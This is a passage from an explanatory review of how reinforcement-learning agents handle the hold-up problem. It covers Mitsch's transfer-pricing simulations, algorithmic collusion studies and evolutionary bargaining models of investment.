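In the main experiments, the cost of raw materials and the strength of demand are constant. Mitsch repeated these experiments with both varying randomly around averages of 60 and 100, with standard deviations of 5 and 10. The divisions invest before they observe the fluctuations and choose the quantity afterwards.

Fluctuations raise average profit because the divisions trade more when conditions are good and less when they are bad. In theory, the fluctuations add 2.08 to joint profit at the lower noise level and 8.33 at the higher one. The larger figure exceeds the benefit of patience in the symmetric case, so noisy runs have to be compared with each other rather than with the original runs. Mitsch found that the agents behaved similarly at all three noise levels.

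The results followed a similar pattern under the other two exploration policies. With equal costs, joint profit was highest under the Boltzmann policy and lowest under the ε-greedy policy. Agents following the ε-greedy policy stop exploring after round 1,000, so the pattern doesn't depend on continued experimentation. Because these agents still earned the least, experimentation can't be the only thing that kept profits down, and some of them must have settled on poor investments.

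The upper confidence bound policy keeps exploring during the evaluation because it gives a bonus to rarely tried amounts. With Mitsch's settings, an amount that a division has drawn from a rule 91 times in 1,000 rounds still receives a bonus of about 8. In an exception to the findings on shares, myopic agents that used this policy earned more for headquarters when costs were unequal if the seller received less than the recommended share.

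These checks didn't vary several features that could change the effect of patience. Mitsch used one learning rate and one length of learning period, and always let the divisions see both previous investments. Both divisions also had the same discount factor in every run, so the results don't show whether one patient division would be enough to raise investment.

### Adding a second buyer

Two months later, *Specific investments under negotiated transfer pricing* (Mitsch, 2023) extended the simulation to one seller and two buyers. The seller makes a component for both buyers and divides the surplus from each trade with that buyer. All three divisions invest at the same time. Each now observes three past investments, which requires 125 rules and 1,375 estimates, so Mitsch doubled the learning period to 2,000 rounds.

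The follow-up reports average investments for two cases. In one, the buyers have the same costs as in the original symmetric case, and the seller receives half of the surplus from each trade. In the other, the buyers can invest much more cheaply, and the seller receives a quarter.

| | Seller invests | Each buyer invests | Joint profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original buyer costs, equal shares** | | | |
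| Second-best prediction | 4 | 4 | 176 |
| Myopic agents | 5.13 | 5.13 | 177.9 |
| Patient agents | 10.02 | 10.02 | 189.8 |
| First-best benchmark | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| **Cheaper investment for buyers, a quarter to the seller** | | | |
| Second-best prediction | 2.46 | 16.65 | 226.59 |
| Myopic agents | 4.27 | 18.41 | 233.7 |
| Patient agents | 6.82 | 25.24 | 258.5 |
| First-best benchmark | 14.56 | 32.79 | 291.15 |

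The case with equal shares nearly repeats the original experiment. The seller's investment now lowers the cost of components for two buyers, but Mitsch also made it twice as expensive, so the seller faces the same problem with all the amounts of money doubled, and the investment benchmarks remain 10 and 4. Mitsch also doubled the seller's β, which keeps the randomness of its choices the same. The effect of patience persists in this larger learning problem, but the result comes from the same author, model and learning method, so it is weak evidence that other agents would behave in the same way.

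It also has the same weakness as the original result. Patient agents reached the efficient investment on average, but their profit closed slightly less than 60 per cent of the gap. The standard deviation of 2.62 again implies that many runs ended well above or below 10.

In the case with cheaper buyers, patient agents invested more than myopic ones but still well below the first-best level. The seller's investment was 60 per cent higher and the buyers' was 37 per cent higher, compared with 95 per cent for all three divisions in the other case. Profit with patient agents was about halfway between the second-best and first-best levels.

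This doesn't necessarily contradict the two-division result, in which patience was harmful when costs were unequal, because the costs here are less unequal. An investment costs the seller 4.5 times as much as it costs a buyer, but the seller's investment serves two trades, so the ratio per trade is only 2.25, compared with 5 in the unequal-cost two-division case. The seller also receives a quarter of the surplus instead of a tenth.

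The follow-up also shows that an unequal division of the surplus can make patience harmful even without unequal costs. Mitsch returned to the original buyer costs, for which equal shares are best, and reduced the seller's share to a quarter. Patient agents then earned less for headquarters than myopic agents did.

Moving the shares towards equality helped patient agents in the more lopsided cases:

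- When both buyers could invest cheaply, theory recommended a quarter for the seller. For discount factors above 0.4, headquarters earned more by giving the seller a larger share. The weighted average of the successful shares was 0.386, although Mitsch's rule of thumb is again a third.
- When one buyer's costs were about twice the other's, theory recommended giving the seller three quarters of the surplus from trade with the high-cost buyer and a quarter from trade with the low-cost one. The averages of the shares that worked better were 0.586 and 0.414.
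- When the two buyers' costs differed only slightly, the recommended shares of 0.55 and 0.45 remained the best choice.

Mitsch also suggests why even myopic agents invest slightly more than the second-best amount. At first the agents don't know the consequences of their investments, so they invest moderately and then gradually invest less. But Mitsch adds that in preliminary runs, the estimates settled slightly above the theoretical values whatever the starting level of investment, so a high starting point can't be the whole explanation.

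Continued random choice fits this finding better but only partly explains it. For the case with cheaper buyers, the calculation for myopic agents that know the true profits gives average investments of 3.6 for the seller and 17.2 for each buyer. This accounts for nearly two thirds of the seller's excess over the second-best prediction, but only about a third of the buyers'. The blending of rules, which the calculation leaves out, may contribute to the remaining excess.

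### A hold-up environment for other algorithms

Researchers can use a more recent software package, *Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026), to train agents other than fuzzy Q-learners on a task inspired by the hold-up problem. The package includes 20 simulated environments in which agents' interests partly conflict, and Pant and Yu tested 16 learning algorithms on them.

One of these environments, PartnerHoldUp, represents a specialised supplier and a more powerful buyer. In each of 100 rounds, both choose how much of their endowment to contribute to the relationship. Contributions have diminishing returns, and the pair receives a bonus only if both contribute. A parameter, set to 0.85, represents the supplier's dependence on the buyer.

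In the hold-up problem, a supplier first sinks its money and a buyer then decides how much of the return to take. In this environment, each agent instead chooses a single "cooperation level" per round, which represents both investing and treating the partner well. An agent that contributes little could be underinvesting or exploiting its partner, and the environment gives no way to tell which.

The package also represents dependence in an unusual way. Pant and Yu let users choose among three rules for calculating rewards. Under the "private" rule, each agent receives only its own payoff, as in Mitsch's simulations. Under the "cooperative" rule, both receive the average payoff. The "integrated" rule adds the partner's payoff, weighted by dependence, to the agent's own. If the 0.85 enters the reward in this way, a dependent supplier benefits when the buyer does well, whereas in the hold-up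 problem the supplier loses what the buyer takes after the investment.

It is also unclear how much one round affects the next. Pant and Yu write that exploiting the partner destroys the relationship's productive capacity for the rest of the episode. But they also say that in this group of environments, the agents' actions do not change any lasting feature of the relationship. Without some lasting effect, the environment could not be used to test patience.

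The published averages combine PartnerHoldUp with four other environments, so they don't show which algorithms would sustain investment under the threat of hold-up. Under the integrated rule, ISAC, in which each agent learns separately, earned an average of 65,364 across the five environments. Agents choosing at random earned 17,595, and IPPO, which also uses separate learners, earned 13,489. An equilibrium policy calculated from game theory earned 19,095 on the four environments where it was available. Separate learners can evidently do much better than the equilibrium policy or worse than chance, depending on the algorithm.

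One result specific to PartnerHoldUp is that MASAC, an algorithm that uses information about all the agents during training, was numerically unstable, and some of its recorded returns were not valid numbers. This technical failure in training is not evidence about whether the agents would have chosen to cooperate.

Pant and Yu's main experiments vary the environment, the algorithm, the reward rule and the random seed. They keep each algorithm's other settings fixed, so they do not compare myopic with patient agents. The code is public, so a researcher could repeat the PartnerHoldUp runs with different discount factors. The private reward rule would be the best starting point, because the integrated and cooperative rules give even a myopic agent a reason to care about its partner's payoff.

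## Why patience raised investment among Q-learning agents

When investment costs were equal, Mitsch's patient divisions invested 9.59 on average, nearly twice as much as myopic ones. They may have learned reciprocity, answering a partner's low investment with low investment of their own. They may also have locked in to high amounts early in learning, without discovering that a lower amount would earn them more. Lock-in involves no threat of retaliation. The 9.59 average fits both explanations.

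### Reciprocity and lock-in

Each division sees both investments from the previous round, so it can learn a different response to each situation. It might invest 10 after a round in which both invested 10, and 5 after any other round. A partner that underinvests would then lose future profit, and a discount factor of 0.9 is well above the 0.62 needed for this threat to work. But a division would have to discover the threat by accident, by underinvesting, receiving lower investment in return, and then lowering its estimate of the value of underinvesting.

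Lock-in can happen because a patient agent's estimates take much longer to settle than a myopic agent's. Suppose a division earns 50 whenever it invests 10, and its estimate of the value of investing 10 starts at zero. With Mitsch's learning rate of 0.5, a myopic agent's estimate rises to 25 after one correction and 37.5 after two, and eventually settles at 50. A patient agent's estimate also includes earnings from future rounds, so it settles at 500, and each correction closes only a twentieth of the remaining gap. After 14 corrections, it has reached 256. Mitsch's divisions corrected each estimate fewer than 15 times on average.

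Estimates for rarely chosen amounts fall behind those for amounts chosen often. Suppose investing 5 would earn 56.77, but the patient agent tried it only once, when its estimate for investing 10 was 100. Its estimate for investing 5 is then 73, while its estimate for investing 10 rises to 256. Under Mitsch's Boltzmann policy, about a third of the way through learning, the agent would choose 5, the more profitable amount, about once in 5,000 draws between the two. A myopic agent with the same experience would choose 5 a quarter of the time. A few more tries of 5 would close most of the gap between the patient agent's estimates, but the agent is unlikely to make them.

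### Tests that would tell them apart

| Change to the simulation | If patient agents reciprocate | If they are locked in |
|---|---|---|
| Force one division to underinvest for a round | Its partner invests less, which makes underinvesting unprofitable | Any reply is accidental and need not make underinvesting unprofitable |
| Remove the memory of past investments | Investment falls to about 5 | Investment can stay near 10 |
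| Lengthen the learning period | Investment stays high | Investment falls towards 5 |
| Start the estimates at different values | Little changes | The final investment changes too |

Removing the memory also leaves each division with 11 estimates instead of 275, so each estimate receives far more corrections in 1,000 rounds. Investment might then fall because the agents learned faster, even if they had never reciprocated. Shortening the learning period to about 160 rounds would keep the average number of corrections per estimate roughly the same.

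Mitsch reports none of these tests in the first paper, and no forced deviation or version without memory in the follow-up with a second buyer. The follow-up doubles the learning period, but each division has five times as many estimates, so the average number of corrections per estimate falls from at most 15 to at most 12. The starting level of investment made no difference in the preliminary runs, which is some evidence against lock-in, but Mitsch gives no figures for those runs and doesn't say whether the agents were patient.

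### Learning to withhold trust

The best evidence for reciprocity comes from the trust game, which resembles a small hold-up problem. In *Decoding trust*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had two Q-learning agents play this game repeatedly, swapping the roles of investor and trustee each round. The investor could keep 1 unit of money or send it to the trustee, who then received 3 units and either returned half or kept everything. In a single round, a selfish trustee returns nothing, so the investor should send nothing.

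With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agents at first behaved roughly as this theory predicts. Trustees learned that betrayal earned them more, and investors stopped sending money. After about a hundred rounds, betrayal had lost its advantage because investors were sending so little. Trustees began to return money, and investors began to send it again. In the long run, trustees preferred to return half in every situation. Investors sent money if the trustee had last chosen to return half, and withheld it after a betrayal.

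Zheng and colleagues saw this pattern directly in the agents' estimates, which is better evidence that the agents responded conditionally than high average trust would be. Trust was common only when the discount factor was high and the learning rate low. At a discount factor of 0.1, the agents gave too little weight to future returns, and at a learning rate of 0.9 they overwrote their experience too quickly. Frequent random choices also reduced trust.

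The investors' punishment was mild. If the roles were fixed, a trustee could betray, choose to return money in the next round when there was none to return, and regain the investor's trust. By repeating this, it would earn 3 and 0 in alternate rounds instead of 1.5 every round, which is worth about 5 per cent more at a discount factor of 0.9. Agents can therefore learn to respond to betrayal without making every kind of betrayal unprofitable.

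Mitsch's divisions had less opportunity to learn this. Their learning rate was 0.5 and they learned for 1,000 rounds, whereas Zheng and colleagues ran each simulation for 100 million. A larger trust game also suggests that short runs can mislead. *Payoffs and perception mediate environmental feedback in an N-player trust game* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) randomly matched 240 investors with 120 trustees in each round. Investors could see a rough measure of their trustee's trustworthiness, so they could still respond to past behaviour. In a control experiment, giving more weight to future rewards made trust emerge earlier. But when Guo and colleagues extended three of their settings from 12,000 rounds to 36,000, trust kept declining in two and recovered late in the third.

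### Forced price cuts

Researchers have run the forced-deviation test many times on pricing algorithms. Two competing firms face much the same problem as Mitsch's divisions. They jointly earn more if both keep prices high, but each can gain in the current round by undercutting the other. Calvano and colleagues (2020) gave two Q-learning agents 15 possible prices, a memory of both agents' previous prices and a discount factor of 0.95. Prices settled well above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one agent to undercut for one period, its rival also cut its price, and both prices then returned to their earlier levels. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the agents had learned a scheme of reward and punishment.

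Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs and found the same pattern. When they forced one agent to undercut its rival, the rival cut its own price in 1,013 pairs, and the undercut lost money in 92 per cent of them. They then forced an agent to raise its price, which should benefit a rival. The rival's price still fell in 960 pairs, and prices again returned to their earlier levels.

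This result alone doesn't rule out a punishment rule, because such a rule may respond to any departure from the agreed price. A more telling result is that in 89 per cent of pairs, prices eventually returned to the same pattern from every possible combination of previous prices. Prices in these pairs would have recovered after any disturbance, so their recovery after an undercut is not evidence of a scheme designed to punish undercutting.

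The researchers also fixed the strategy of each agent's rival and calculated the best reply to it, which earned 17.5 per cent more than the agent's own behaviour. In five pairs trained until their choices stopped changing, the gain was still 10.4 per cent. The rival's response usually made a single undercut unprofitable, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but a better-planned deviation from the high price was still profitable.

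The agents' behaviour also depended on the partner they had trained with. On a scale from 0 at the competitive price to 1 at the monopoly price, the original pairs averaged 0.67. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched agents from different runs and stopped them from learning further, the average fell to 0.13. Agents that had learned a general rule of cooperating with cooperators should have done better with new partners. Most agents also failed to cooperate with a scripted opponent that kept its price high until someone undercut it, then kept it low permanently. Within four periods, 77 per cent of the agents had undercut it.

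*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the policies of colluding Q-learners punish each agent's deviations. However, the evidence it cites is the 2020 experiment, whose interpretation the newer audit disputes.

In Mitsch's simulation, a researcher should therefore force a division to overinvest as well as underinvest, match it with a partner from another run, and calculate whether a planned course of underinvestment would have been profitable.

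### Cooperation without memory

Agents sometimes cooperate even when they cannot observe past choices and so cannot retaliate. Waltman and Kaymak (2008) found that Q-learning firms without memory could still hold back output, which keeps prices high. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) reported that agents without memory also cooperated much of the time in a prisoner's dilemma when the gains from cooperation were large, even though each agent always earns more in the current round by defecting.

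Abada and Lambin (2023) attributed apparent collusion among Q-learning agents to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategy. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) lists three conditions that earlier work had identified for such cooperation without memory: exploration is low, agents update their value estimates only for the actions they choose, and they often choose the same action as each other. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) removed the second condition in simulations of myopic agents. When the agents also learned what other prices would have earned, prices fell to the competitive level.

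Mitsch's divisions also learn only about the amounts they draw. A formula determines every profit, so the simulation could easily show them what each of the other amounts would have earned. If patient agents still invested about 10 with this information, lock-in would be a much less likely explanation.

Mitsch's myopic agents invested close to 5, so they don't seem to have been locked in at high amounts. An explanation based on lock-in therefore has to account for the effect of patience, and it could do so because patient agents' estimates settle more slowly. This possibility also weakens a common argument for reciprocity. Calvano and colleagues (2023) called collusion "genuine" when a reward-punishment scheme sustains it, and "spurious" when the algorithms have failed to find a profitable undercut. They treated dependence on the discount factor as one sign of genuine collusion. But in a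 simulation with only 1,000 rounds of learning, the discount factor also determines how far the estimates have settled, so an effect of patience could equally be spurious.

### What researchers have proved

Chica, Guo and Lerman (2025) proved in *Learning to Charge More* that lock-in can occur under conditions close to Mitsch's. Their agents remember the previous round, start with every estimate at zero and explore with the Boltzmann policy until a deadline. With positive probability, they then charge a high price forever. The proof uses the case in which every agent happens to choose the high price throughout exploration. The estimate for that price grows, while the estimates for undercutting stay at zero because no agent has tried it.

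The theorem gives a minimum probability for this outcome. With two agents and 11 possible actions, that minimum cannot exceed 1 in 14,641. It is so low because it covers only one of the many paths that could lead to lock-in. The theorem therefore shows that lock-in is possible, but not how common it is. The formula implies that the minimum rises with the discount factor, because a patient agent's estimate for a repeated action grows larger. The same argument shows that agents can get stuck at the competitive price, so lock-in doesn't always favour cooperation.

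Chica and colleagues also give conditions under which the learned estimates amount to a trigger strategy, and show that sufficiently patient agents have no reason to deviate from it. They note that if high prices persist after long exploration, when agents have revised their estimates of the value of undercutting many times, those prices would reflect learned punishment. This is a good reason to lengthen Mitsch's learning period.

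*Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand et al., 2023) proves that Q-learning agents can learn a conditional strategy called Pavlov, or "win-stay, lose-shift". Two Pavlov players cooperate after a round in which they made the same choice and defect after a round in which their choices differed. A single defection therefore leads to one round of mutual defection, after which both cooperate again. The proof requires suitably high starting estimates and has both players share one set of estimates, whereas Mitsch's divisions started with estimates of zero and learned separately.

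Pavlov would also be too lenient for the two-division model. Suppose the divisions choose between investing 5 and 10. A division that invests 5 while its partner invests 10 gains 6.77, then loses only 4.17 in the one round when both invest 5, so cheating is profitable at any discount factor. If both instead invested nothing for one round, the division would lose 16.67, enough to deter it if it is patient. Mitsch's divisions have enough memory to follow such a rule, but they would have to learn a harsher response than Pavlov's.

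In simulations of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation depends on the learning rate as well as on patience. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes two-player experiments in which cooperation was highest when agents had a high discount factor and a low learning rate. But when the learning rate was low, even short-sighted agents cooperated moderately, and fear of losing future rewards cannot explain much of that cooperation.

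These results mostly concern agents that store their estimates in a table. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) found that algorithms using neural networks learned collusive strategies faster than Q-learning in some runs. High prices therefore do not always require slow learning, although slow learning may still explain Mitsch's result.

### Why patience backfired when costs were unequal

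In Mitsch's most lopsided case, the seller receives a tenth of the surplus. First-best investment would leave it with no profit, while not investing would earn it at least 6.67 a round. No degree of patience would make first-best investment worthwhile for the seller, so patient agents missed the first-best outcome, as would be expected.

This does not explain why patient buyers invested less (26.94) than myopic buyers (32.85). A more modest agreement would have helped both sides. If the seller invested 3 and the buyer 40, the seller would earn 24.95 and the buyer 125.00, compared with 22.63 and 113.17 at second-best. A discount factor of about 0.46 is enough to sustain this agreement, by the usual trigger-strategy calculation. Reciprocity therefore gives patient agents a reason to invest more than myopic ones, but not less.

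Lock-in can explain both results. A patient agent may get stuck on any amount that makes a profit, because the amount's estimated value rises above zero and keeps growing, while early losses discourage the agent from trying other amounts again. If so, its average investment across many runs should be near the average of the profitable amounts. The table applies this rule to the 11 amounts that each division stores, assuming that its partners invest their actual averages.

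| Simulation and division | Profitable amounts | Their average | Patient agents invested | First-best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two divisions, equal costs: each | 0 to 20 | 10 | 9.59 | 10 |
| Two divisions, unequal costs: seller | 0 to 5 | 2.5 | 1.42 | 10 |
| Two divisions, unequal costs: buyer | 0 to 50 | 25 | 26.94 | 50 |
| Three divisions, equal shares: each | 0 to 20 | 10 | 10.02 | 10 |
| Three divisions, cheaper buyers: seller | 0 to 15 | 7.5 | 6.82 | 14.56 |
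| Three divisions, cheaper buyers: each buyer | 0 to 50 | 25 | 25.24 | 32.79 |

The rule comes within 2 of every average. In the equal-cost cases, the profitable amounts average 10, which is also the first-best investment, so agents that were stuck would look as if they had learned to cooperate. The unequal-cost cases are more informative because the two figures differ, and there the agents' investments are much closer to the average of the profitable amounts.

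The variation between runs also supports this explanation. In the two-division simulations, the standard deviation of patient agents' investments rose with the number of profitable amounts, from about 1.4 for the seller with two to 3.17 for divisions with five and 8.54 for the buyer with all 11. Part of this increase would occur under any explanation, because the buyer loses little by investing somewhat too much or too little.

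Lock-in may also explain why headquarters did better by giving the seller a larger share when the agents were patient. If the seller receives a third of the surplus instead of a tenth, it can profitably invest 10, so the average of its profitable amounts rises from 2.5 to 5. Every amount up to 50 remains profitable for the buyer, so its average stays at 25. If the divisions invested these averages, joint profit would rise from about 135 to 142.

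This rule is a rough guide, fitted after the results were known. It treats all profitable amounts as equally likely, although agents should favour the better ones, and it ignores that fuzzy Q-learning blends amounts. It is also sensitive to the cut-off. In the two-division case with equal costs, investing 20 earns a profit of just 0.9, and leaving it out would lower the average from 10 to 7.5.

A longer learning period would test the rule. If patient agents were locked in, divisions with equal costs should reduce their investment from about 10 towards 5, while the buyer with low costs should raise its investment from 27 towards 33. If the divisions with equal costs had instead learned to reciprocate, their investment should stay near 10.

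## Agents that must also learn how to divide the return

In Mitsch's simulations, a formula divided the surplus. Agents that also learn the division might settle on one that protects investment or one that discourages it. In the example where adapting a unit costs the seller 8 and raises its value to the buyer from 10 to 22, the seller has to receive at least 8 more for an adapted unit than for an unadapted one to recover the cost. An equal split gives the seller only 6 more.

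### Why a slow learner can get a better offer

Economists call the last part of that example, where the buyer proposes a price and the seller responds, an ultimatum game. Backward induction predicts an offer of 1, which the seller accepts.

Learning agents may not reach that point. If the seller rejects an offer of 1 for an adapted unit, it loses 1 and the buyer loses 21, so the seller learns only slowly that accepting is better, while the buyer quickly learns that low offers are risky. Suppose the seller has learned to accept an offer of 1 in 55 per cent of rounds and an offer of 5 in 80 per cent. The buyer earns 11.55 on average by offering 1 and 13.60 by offering 5, so it starts to offer 5. The seller then rarely receives an offer of 1 and has little chance to learn to accept it.

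*Learning in extensive-form games* (Roth and Erev, 1995) compared simple learning models with people's behaviour in three games for which backward induction makes similar predictions. With experience, people approached the prediction in two of the games but not in the ultimatum game. The models tracked this behaviour in all three, so the same kind of learning can lead to the predicted outcome in one game and away from it in another.

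Gale, Binmore and Samuelson (1995), in *Learning to be imperfect*, studied learning under continual random disturbances. They argued that responders in the ultimatum game are likely to behave more erratically than proposers, and that learning can then settle on offers well above the minimum. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2023) traces their original result to a bias in the disturbances, which made some strategies more likely to appear than others.

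To estimate how much small mistakes would help the seller, suppose it knows what each offer is worth but chooses by the Boltzmann policy, which makes small mistakes more common than large ones. If the seller almost never errs, the buyer can offer next to nothing. The buyer also offers little if the seller chooses almost at random, because a higher offer then barely improves the chance of acceptance. Between these extremes, the buyer's best offer for an adapted unit peaks at 4.79, when the randomness parameter β is about 3.75. That offer is 22 per cent of the surplus and doesn't cover the cost of 8.

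### Patient agents learn to hold out

A responder that looks ahead can do better. In *Decoding fairness*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had two Q-learning agents repeatedly divide 1 unit of money. The proposer offered 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8. Without seeing the offer, the responder chose one of the same amounts as the least it would accept. Both agents knew the offer and the minimum from the previous round. They swapped roles every round and kept separate estimates for each role.

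In *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran each simulation for 100 million rounds before recording the results, with agents making a random choice 1 per cent of the time. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, most agents ended up offering 0.5 and refusing less. These choices had a frequency of about 85 per cent, and 0.3 made up the rest. When the discount factor was lowered to 0.1, the agents settled on 0.3. Fair division was also unstable at a learning rate of 0.9, because the agents overwrote their experience too quickly.

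The agents first abandoned choices that prevented a deal. Responders stopped demanding 0.8, so proposers no longer had a reason to offer it. By about round 60,000, nearly every round ended in a deal. Some responders that had been accepting 0.3 then held out for 0.5. If the proposer raised its offer to 0.5, both agents stayed there. Otherwise the responder went back to accepting 0.3.

A responder that holds out for a larger share earns less now and gains only later. If the roles are fixed, which made little difference to the results, and the discount factor is 0.9, accepting 0.3 in every round is worth 3 in total. Refusing for n rounds and then receiving 0.5 in every later round is worth 5 × 0.9ⁿ, which exceeds 3 if the proposer gives way after at most four refusals. With a discount factor below 0.6, holding out is worth less than accepting, even if the proposer gives way after one refusal.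 In one set of simulations with a discount factor of 0.6 and a learning rate of 0.12, the fair and the low division were about equally common.

The same calculation fits the results when the researchers changed the low offer. With a low offer of 0.1, a patient responder can refuse 15 times without losing overall, and the agents almost always settled on 0.5. With a low offer of 0.45, the responder only breaks even by refusing once, and the agents settled on the low offer about half the time.

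Zhang and colleagues then added a fairness reward, which each agent received on top of its payoff whenever the two payoffs were equal. Increasing the weight on this reward raised the frequency of 0.5 offers from about 85 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

Responders reacted less predictably. With a fairness reward of 0.2 and equal weight on both objectives, proposers almost always offered 0.5, but responders set their minimum at 0.3 more often than at 0.5. The researchers called this "forgiving" because it saves the deal when a fair proposer occasionally makes a low offer. At higher fairness weights, most responders returned to a minimum of 0.5. When only fairness counted, all three minimums became about equally common, because rejecting an offer leaves both agents with zero, which is also an equal outcome.

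A forgiving seller no longer threatens to refuse a low price, so it depends on the buyer's own preference for fairness. The fairness reward also compares only what each agent gets from the division. To protect an investor, it would have to include the cost of the investment.

### From a learned split to an investment

In these simulations no agent invests, and the sum to divide never changes. To apply them to the 8, 10 and 22 example, suppose the buyer and seller learn one division for adapted units and another for unadapted ones, choosing from the same three shares. The table gives the extra revenue the seller would earn by adapting a unit.

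| Seller's share of an unadapted unit | 0.3 of an adapted unit | 0.5 of an adapted unit | 0.8 of an adapted unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.6 | 8 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 6 | 12.6 |
| 0.8 | −1.4 | 3 | 9.6 |

If the seller receives half the return on both adapted and unadapted units, its gain from investing is still less than the cost of 8. A share of 0.8 for adapted units would be enough, but the learning agents abandoned it early. Patience can therefore make the division fairer and still leave the investment unprofitable. If the agents happened to settle on a seller's share of 0.5 for adapted units and 0.3 for unadapted ones, the seller would just break even.

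The learned share matters even less in the two-division model with equal costs. If short-sighted divisions learned to give the seller 0.3 of the surplus, the seller would invest 2.4 and the buyer 5.6. Joint profit would be 86.72, compared with 88 under an equal split and 100 with first-best investment. A split that ignores who invested therefore leaves most of the hold-up problem unsolved, whether the programmer imposes it or the agents learn it.

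### How a custom survives in a population

Evolutionary models allow the division to depend on the investment. Sellers and buyers from large populations meet in pairs, observe what others have done, and choose the best reply to it. Occasionally one acts at random. In the simplest models the agents are myopic, since they consider only the current deal. But they know the payoffs and can calculate a best reply, which a Q-learning agent cannot do.

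Most of these models use the demand game, in which both parties make claims at the same time and get nothing if the claims exceed the total. Any division can become a custom, because once buyers claim 30 out of 100, a seller does best by claiming 70.

Stochastic stability is a way of predicting which custom will last. A custom is stochastically stable if the population still follows it for a sizeable part of the time as random mistakes become extremely rare. Dislodging a custom usually takes many mistakes at once, so the population ends up spending nearly all its time following the customs that are hardest to dislodge.

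Suppose the custom gives sellers 70 and buyers 30, and some buyers start claiming 31 by mistake. A seller that still claims 70 gets nothing from those buyers, while a seller that claims 69 makes a deal with everyone. Claiming 69 is better once more than 1 in 70 buyers, or 1.4 per cent, claim 31. Buyers have less to lose from a failed deal, so they drop to 29 only if more than 1 in 30 sellers, or 3.3 per cent, claim 71. The custom therefore moves towards equality more easily than away from it. An equal split is the hardest custom to dislodge, because either side lowers its claim only if about 2 per cent of the other side claims 51. *An Evolutionary Model of the Hold-up Problem* (Kolm, 2010) describes the general version of this result, which Peyton Young proved in 1993 for the case where nobody has to create the total being divided.

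### A custom that repays the investment

The prediction changes when one party creates the total by investing. *Why sunk costs matter for bargaining outcomes* (Tröger, 2002) and *Does Evolution Solve the Hold-up Problem?* (Ellingsen and Robles, 2000) added an investment decision to the demand game. Both found that efficient investment prevails in the long run.

An example from Ellingsen and Robles has the same payoffs as the later Stockholm experiment, where a seller could spend 60 to create 100. Splitting the 100 equally would leave a seller who invested with a loss of 10, so equal division, the custom that lasts longest when the total is fixed, cannot last here.

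When no seller invests, buyers have no experience of investors, so their expectations about how investors behave can change at random without lowering their payoffs. At some point, buyers may come to expect an investor to claim 99, and would then claim only 1. If one seller then invests by mistake and claims 99, it makes a profit of 39. Other sellers see this and do the same.

Once everyone invests, buyers' mistakes gradually push the custom towards an equal split. Investing still earns a profit of 1 when the seller's share has fallen to 61, but it earns nothing at 60, where a few greedier buyers are enough to make sellers stop investing. Buyers then no longer have experience of sellers who invest, their expectations drift, and the cycle can start again. The custom of 61 for the seller and 39 for the buyer lasts because it is the hardest to dislodge.

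Under this custom, the seller recovers the 60 even though it has already been spent when the two sides bargain. Nobody in the model cares about fairness or future deals. Sellers stop investing under a custom that does not repay them, and that custom disappears along with the investment. But the model does not explain generosity, because it leaves the seller with 1 of the 40 in profit, whereas the most common offer in Stockholm was 80, which gives each side 20.

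Under Tröger's rule, the investor gets about the larger of two shares: half the total, or the smallest share that makes efficient investment worthwhile even to an investor who expects to keep the whole return from any other investment. In the 8, 10 and 22 example, the seller could hope for 10 by leaving the unit alone, so it needs a price of 18 to make 10 after paying 8 to adapt the unit. Half the total is only 11, so the predicted price is about 18 and the buyer keeps 4.

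The investor does even better if it can choose among many similar investments. Suppose the seller in the other example could also spend 59 to create 98.5. It could then hope for a profit of 39.5, so it would invest the full 60 only if it expected to receive almost all of the 100.

Tröger saw the result as support for equity theory, the idea that people who contribute more to creating something have a stronger claim to it. Dawid and MacLeod disputed this reading in an early draft of *Hold-up and the Evolution of Investment and Bargaining Norms*, pointing out that the investor can take nearly everything even when the investment adds little. At the price of 18, for example, the seller recovers the 8 it spent and also gets 10, the amount the unit was worth to the buyer without any investment.

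### If the buyer makes the only offer

Ellingsen and Robles also examined the case where the buyer makes a single offer after the seller invests. Under backward induction, the seller then invests almost nothing, but nearly any level of investment is stochastically stable, including the efficient one.

Suppose sellers invest 60 and buyers offer 80 because they wrongly expect sellers to refuse anything less. As long as every buyer offers 80, nobody discovers the error. If one buyer accidentally offers 70, the seller accepts, and the other buyers copy it. Further accidents bring the price below 60, and sellers stop investing. Buyers' expectations about investors can then drift until a seller who invests by accident makes a profit, and other sellers start investing again. Because accidents happening one at a time can end investment or restore it, the model does not predict any particular level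 of investment.

The two bargaining rules give different results because the first greedy buyer gains under only one of them. In the ultimatum game, the seller sees the low offer and accepts it, so the buyer gains immediately. In the demand game, the seller has already made its usual claim, which is incompatible with the buyer's larger one, so the buyer gets nothing. A custom in the demand game can therefore survive isolated mistakes that would undo the same custom in an ultimatum game.

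*Crying Over Spilt Milk* reaches a more optimistic conclusion about ultimatum bargaining, finding that under some conditions a custom can evolve in which both parties recover what they invested and split the remaining surplus equally. Some buyers in Stockholm chose this division, which would also make investing worthwhile in the 8, 10 and 22 example.

### When both parties invest

A custom that gives one investor nearly all of the return cannot protect two investors. In a 2001 paper on the demand game, Dawid and MacLeod found that no stable bargaining custom exists when both parties can invest and investment always succeeds. Once everybody invests, pairs in which only one partner has invested arise only by mistake, so agents have little experience of such pairs and their expectations about them drift. Eventually some agents expect to do better by letting their partner invest alone, and the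 custom breaks down, so investment is generally inefficient.

In their later paper, investment occasionally fails, and an agent that did not invest is occasionally productive anyway. Productive and unproductive agents therefore meet regularly and keep using a custom for dividing their surplus. If an investment has no value with another partner, the stable custom is an equal split, no matter who invested.

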